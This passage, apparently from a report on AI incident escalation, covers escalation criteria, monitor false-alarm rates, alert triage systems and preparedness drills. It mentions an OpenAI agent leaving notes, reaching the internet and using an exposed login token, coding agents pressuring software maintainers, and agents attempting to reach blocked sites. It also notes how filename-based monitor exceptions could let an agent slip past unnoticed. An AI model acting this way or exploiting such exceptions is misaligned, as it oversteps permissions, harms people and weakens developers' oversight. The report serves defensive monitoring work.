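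Neither kind of channel replaces a direct warning to the people affected, such as the Philadelphia police. The developer can limit its legal exposure by keeping that warning to the facts and leaving out its views about the cause.

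## Do escalation rules written in advance catch the right events?

Once somebody reports an odd event, the organisation's escalation rules determine who hears about it next. People usually write those rules with the last incident in mind, then have to apply them to a different one. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of such rules so far in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They drew up eight criteria for escalating AI incidents and applied them to ten documented incidents.

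The criteria help governments decide whether an incident needs an international response, so the threshold is higher than it would be inside a company. "Escalate" means countries have to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. A discarded incident may still need urgent action from a developer or the police.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

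An assessor asks these questions in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the event, and how confident is the assessor about that?
2. Does existing law put the event out of scope, as it often does for military systems?
3. Did the event involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, the assessor escalates at once.
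4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor judges them as a group from here on.
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and is that harm at level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other systems or countries may share?

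An incident escalates if it meets the third criterion, or if it reaches level 4 and crosses borders. An incident that doesn't escalate becomes an alert if it was a revealing near miss, or if it matters across borders but isn't severe. The assessor discards the rest.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored attackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
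| Users of Grok made sexualised deepfakes, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Severity, once grouped |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate | Severity, once grouped |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | A warning sign without severe harm |
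| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
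| A Russian-linked network seeded chatbots' training data with propaganda | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

In the espionage case, the attackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside their own software to speed up attacks on critical infrastructure in several countries. AI clearly contributed and no exclusion applied, so the incident passed the first two questions. It also met the third, which triggered immediate escalation before anyone had to estimate the damage. However, none of the three conditions in that question obviously describes customers misusing a product that worked as designed, though loss of control is the closest. An assessor who read that condition strictly would have had to wait for evidence of level 4 harm, which people seldom have on the first day.

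The school shooting case did not get past the first question because AI did not cause the shooting, though it might have revealed the danger. OpenAI's internal systems had reportedly flagged the user's violent conversations. This outcome follows the rule, but it is awkward because the event was itself a failure to escalate a warning. A developer's own protocol needs rules for what its monitoring reveals about users as well as for what its models do.

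The assessors discarded the ricin case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, but a lack of confirmation doesn't rule it out. A "suspected" grade would keep such a case open until somebody checked.

An assessor would also have discarded the note that an OpenAI agent left on 12 May. It had harmed nobody and concerned one company's server, which was not a matter for foreign governments. By 26 May, when agents were reaching the internet, an assessor might have called it a loss of control. The alert about the coding agent looks more useful in hindsight. It dates from earlier in 2026, and in July Mythos 5 put similar pressure on a maintainer during the UK AI Security Institute's test. A developer that had taken the first case seriously could have tested how its models react when a maintainer says no.

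### Why rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead to under-detection, including in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

Some triggers apply only after harm that the developer can't see. If somebody steals a model's weights, the developer may notice the theft but never learn what the thief did with them. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the result. Their third criterion applies this idea, which they take from public health's always-notify list.

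Most rules also assess incidents one at a time. A single deepfake might score 2 or 3 for severity, while millions would score 4 or 5. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to add together computer incidents that have the same root cause. An AI developer could score the twenty visa filings together in the same way.

Grouping did not fully solve the problem in the test. Gomez and colleagues report that the deepfake and mental health cases escalated on severity once grouped, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the criteria include no rule for combining these scores. Applied literally, the written threshold would not have escalated either case, so the assessors seem to have used their own judgement to fill a gap in the rule. One possible fix is to treat level 3 harm in three or more categories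 as level 4.

Legal thresholds can be impossible to apply. Before a developer can report an "infringement" of fundamental rights, somebody has to list the relevant obligations and work out what a breach of each would look like in the developer's data. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion are easy to measure but very high. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. DORA sets lower thresholds that are still measurable, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

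Finally, nearly all rules are written for events with a beginning and an end. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that continue at a low level across a large population, such as chatbots reinforcing delusions. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Counting this as an incident would keep the trigger permanently on and soon make it meaningless, but excluding it would leave the problem outside the rules.

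### Setting a tolerance

Banks expect some fraud every month, and they escalate when losses exceed a limit set beforehand. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for standing conditions, in three steps:

1. Developers agree on categories of harm. OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap, but nobody can add or compare them.
2. They measure each category continuously. So far they have mostly published one-off studies.
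3. They set a tolerance, such as a sudden rise above the normal rate or a steady increase over several months, and escalate when the rate exceeds it.

This makes sense for the ChatGPT figure, which counts people who show signs of distress, whether or not the chatbot harmed them. The level alone is weak evidence about the cause, but a jump in the week after a new model's release would be a good reason to investigate.

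The method also suits common, minor misbehaviour by agents. Suppose a developer's monitors normally record 40 attempts a week to reach blocked websites. If the attempts are independent, chance alone would produce 60 or more in a week only about once in ten years, so 60 could be the trigger. But attempts by copies of one model are probably not independent, so a real trigger would have to allow for how much the weekly count has varied in the past.

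If the developer recalculates the normal rate every month, a slow rise in misbehaviour will also raise the threshold for escalation, much as NASA's engineers came to accept more and more damage to the shuttle's seals. Keeping the original baseline on the chart makes this drift easier to notice. For behaviour that should never happen, the baseline is zero, so a single event exceeds it.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the few recorded AI incidents provide far too little data for reliable baselines, and that developers hold most of the data that would help. Until developers share it, each will in effect decide for itself what counts as normal.

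### How much can ten incidents prove?

The researchers tested their own criteria on ten incidents, which they chose to cover different kinds of risk. They decided themselves which outcomes were correct, and they knew how each incident had ended. They also varied details such as the number of countries affected, but did not measure whether other assessors would reach the same answers. Even if the incidents had been chosen at random, ten correct answers out of ten would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

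The test also can't show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm, because almost every case was already notorious. The study of national health offices was stronger here because it included harmless events.

The four patterns don't depend much on which incidents are in the sample. For example, a rule that requires an injury can't trigger before someone is hurt. The paper is therefore fairly convincing about why current rules miss incidents, but it is much weaker evidence that its own criteria would work.

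Looser rules would catch more events but also create more noise, which the test did not measure. In December 2025, 36 experts discussed serious incidents at a meeting in London. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports that they worried that narrow definitions overlook near misses and that broad ones create "excessive noise".

### The cost of a sensitive rule

Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs a day, and ten of those runs contain a precursor of serious harm. A monitor flags 90% of the precursors and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs.

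- Real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Total: about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than 1% are real
- Triage at 15 minutes each: about 252 hours a day, or 32 people working eight-hour shifts

The monitor correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless runs, but reviewers still read 111 false alerts for each real one. When real attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Stefan Axelsson with showing that this base-rate problem limits intrusion detection.

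The false-alarm rate determines nearly all of the work. Cutting it to 0.01% would reduce the total to 109 alerts and 27 hours. Improving detection from 90% to 100% would add one real alert a day and hardly any work.

These rates are invented, and a real monitor may do better. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. It got about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from its own deliberate tests, and no alerts at the highest level.

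Computer security teams have had this problem for decades. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports roughly 100 alerts a day at the median organisation and nearly 1,000 at the largest, so the invented developer would be at the top of the range. Other counts are far higher, probably because they include alerts that software handles before any person sees them. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks.

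About half of the centre's alerts were "benign triggers", in which the rule worked correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. AI monitors will probably produce many of these too, since an agent that writes a file for another agent may be doing its job. The network alerts also could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period, and a more sensitive version of the same monitor might not have helped.

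### What too many alerts do to people and rules

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) asked volunteers at an American university to sort simulated security alerts. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts that participants escalated | 83% | 86% |
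| Escalations that were correct | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The second group took longer and escalated many more harmless alerts, but did not miss significantly more real ones. This is mildly reassuring, although the study counted only 51 people's results, and its sessions of about an hour were too short to show the effect of months of false alarms. The study also cites an earlier experiment in which people missed more malicious emails as these became rarer. The effect was clearest when 99% of warnings were false, and the invented developer's reviewers would face a false-alarm rate in that range.

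When a rule is noisy, analysts often add an exception to it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force three years later. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a particular kind of attack.

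Many exceptions are also easy to satisfy. Of those based on a file's location or name, 64% would apply to any program that could choose its own filename. An exception in the rule about notes on the package server, such as "ignore files that look like build records", would have the same weakness, and an agent could meet it without trying to hide. Exceptions therefore need review dates as much as the rules do.

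*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules significantly increased analysts' workload if they were based on a generalised feature of an attack or failed to distinguish successful actions from failed ones. It may therefore be worth separating an AI agent's failed attempts to reach the internet from its successful ones, and sending only the successful ones straight to a person.

### A second look at each alert

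A developer can keep a sensitive monitor if a system that costs less than a human reviewer checks its alerts first. The table applies results from three such systems to the 1,009 alerts. All three handled ordinary security alerts, so the figures show only what such a system might do for a developer.

| Second stage | Alerts left for people | Real ones among them | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,009 | 9 | 252 |
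| AACT, which cut alerts by 61% | 394 | 8.9 | 98 |
| Carbon Filter, which cut false alerts by 82% | 189 | 9 at most | 47 |
| AIDA, which passed about 1.2% of harmless alerts | 20 | 8.7 | 5 |

The first two systems have more realistic track records. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) reports that its system missed 1.36% of malicious alerts over six months in a working security centre. *Carbon Filter* (2025) describes a product that thousands of customers use.

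AIDA comes from Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, who tested language models on 1,247 alerts from a simulated attack. Five common ways of organising a model's investigation all missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. With a screen that poor, the developer would lose about four of its nine real alerts. Three habits explained many of the misses:

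- The models treated an empty search as evidence of innocence. When their searches found nothing, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts.
- Reviewing their own work made them worse. One approach corrected 16 wrong decisions this way and spoiled 79 right ones.
- They did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, although nobody might look at a closed alert again.

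AIDA has one agent commit to a verdict, a second argue against it in a separate context, and a third judge between them. The judge needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts. It may miss more in practice, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from just two kinds of website scanning, and 18% of all the alerts were real, compared with 1% in the developer's example. The design is still worth copying, including for human reviewers. For example, a team could require an on-call engineer who wants to close an alert to write down what they checked and have a colleague try to prove them wrong.

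### Ranking small events together

Reviewers can also start with the alerts most likely to matter. For example, a PDF reader crash, a new user account, and unusually large amounts of outgoing data each deserve little attention alone, but all three on one computer in one day could mean that malware is stealing files.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested this idea on eight sets of alerts. They raised an alert's score if the same machine produced many other alerts around the same time, if those alerts were of different kinds, or if the alert itself was of a rare kind. They also used the alert's official severity and whether it recurred at regular intervals. The combined score ranked a real alert above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone and 50% for guessing.

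OpenAI's May events would probably have scored highly on variety, since the stray file, the first note and the use of an exposed login token all came within six days. A developer would have to group such events by model or experiment rather than by machine, because agents often run on machines that exist for only a few hours. The ranking can't replace triggers for single events, since the first serious anomaly may occur with no others near it. Most of the test data came from artificial networks, and nobody knows yet whether the same scores would work for agents.

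### Testing a protocol without a disaster

A developer can run its rules on old logs to see how many alerts they produce, but this doesn't test the people who have to act on those alerts. One chapter of The Future Society's account is titled "Response capacity exists on paper only".

Tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through what they would do as the organiser reveals a scenario, are the cheapest test. In June 2024, CISA held a four-hour exercise for more than 50 experts about a security incident in an AI-enabled system, focusing on how companies and agencies would share information. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators.

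In-Q-Tel's hour-long role-play, "When AI Goes HAIWIRE", is closer to the problem of a single anomaly. In one scenario Brennen presents, a data scientist finds bias in a deepfake detection tool while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The players have to decide what to do before they know whether the tool misclassified the video.

People know that a tabletop exercise is an exercise, and they have time to think. An unannounced drill shows what they do on an ordinary day. Between January and June 2026, actors walked into American hospitals and clinics and reported a fever, a cough and a pink eye. They were imitating avian influenza, and if anyone asked about contact with sick people, they replied, "Does a sick bird count?" Kyaw, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness*, report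 the results of 73 drills:

| What staff did | Share of drills |
|---|---|
| Asked about symptoms on arrival | 93% |
| Asked about recent travel | 80% |
| Asked about sick or dead animals at triage | 10% |
| Gave the patient a mask and a separate room | 60% |
| Notified the infection control team, or planned to | 55% |

The staff were good at asking the questions they had learned from earlier outbreaks. The actors had not travelled, so the travel question could not help. An AI developer could make the same mistake by drilling its staff only on messages left on a package server.

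*Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reports a similar set of drills in 2015 and 2016, in which New York emergency departments masked and isolated 78% of the actors. The rate in 2026 was only 55%, but emergency departments may not have got worse, since the earlier actors reported recent travel, which made their cases easier to recognise.

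Planted events test monitors and reviewers continuously. A small team adds invented transcripts to the stream of real ones, keeps a sealed list of them, and counts how many lead to the right decision. If reviewers catch all 30 planted events, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate is about 10%, by the rule of three. That limit applies only to events like the planted ones.

Planting events may also keep reviewers attentive. If the developer planted 100 events a day and the monitor flagged 90 of them, one alert in 11 would deserve escalation, instead of one in 112. Reading those 90 extra alerts would take another 22 hours a day. In a study cited in the false-alarm experiment's paper, people who had trained with frequent real threats later found more threats and raised fewer false alarms than people who had trained with rare ones.

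Staff might start to assume that every strange event is a test, much as Mythos 5 treated real people as characters in an exercise. They should respond to each event as real until whoever keeps the list of tests tells them otherwise. The planted material therefore has to be harmless when staff act on it, and it should never lead them to contact an outside organisation.

### Do exercises improve real responses?

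The best evidence comes from Manchester, where health services held two exercises in March 2017 about attacks with many casualties, a tabletop exercise called Elsa and a live one called Socrates. Two months later, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to attacks in Britain that year, nearly all of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21.

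Of those who had taken part in the Socrates exercise, 86% thought it had made a difference to their response, compared with 38% for Elsa (five of only 13 people). People who had taken part in an exercise felt better trained than those who had not, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the other 17 ratings of the response, such as how well they had performed and how clear their role was.

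Skryabina and colleagues call this "strong objective evidence" that the exercises helped, which seems too generous for a survey of people's own impressions. The interviews are more persuasive because they describe particular decisions. Managers used a new draft plan for distributing casualties among hospitals because Socrates had given them confidence in it. One clinician kept operating theatre space free for head injuries after learning in the exercise that this could save lives. Colleagues who had missed the exercises followed the lead of those who had attended, which might explain why the two groups' ratings were so similar.

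Little other research exists. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* found that participants rated exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, which is one of the main reasons for holding them. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a 2025 review, found few publications and advised organisers to choose measures that match an exercise's purpose. Skryabina and colleagues report that exercises and real emergencies often reveal the same faults repeatedly, so organisations evidently don't always fix them.

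All of these studies concern health emergencies, so their results may not carry over to AI development. AI developers can at least collect better data than a survey of impressions. In a drill based on the 27 June alert, an observer could time how long the on-call engineer takes to pause the run, and the developer could repeat the drill six months later with different staff.
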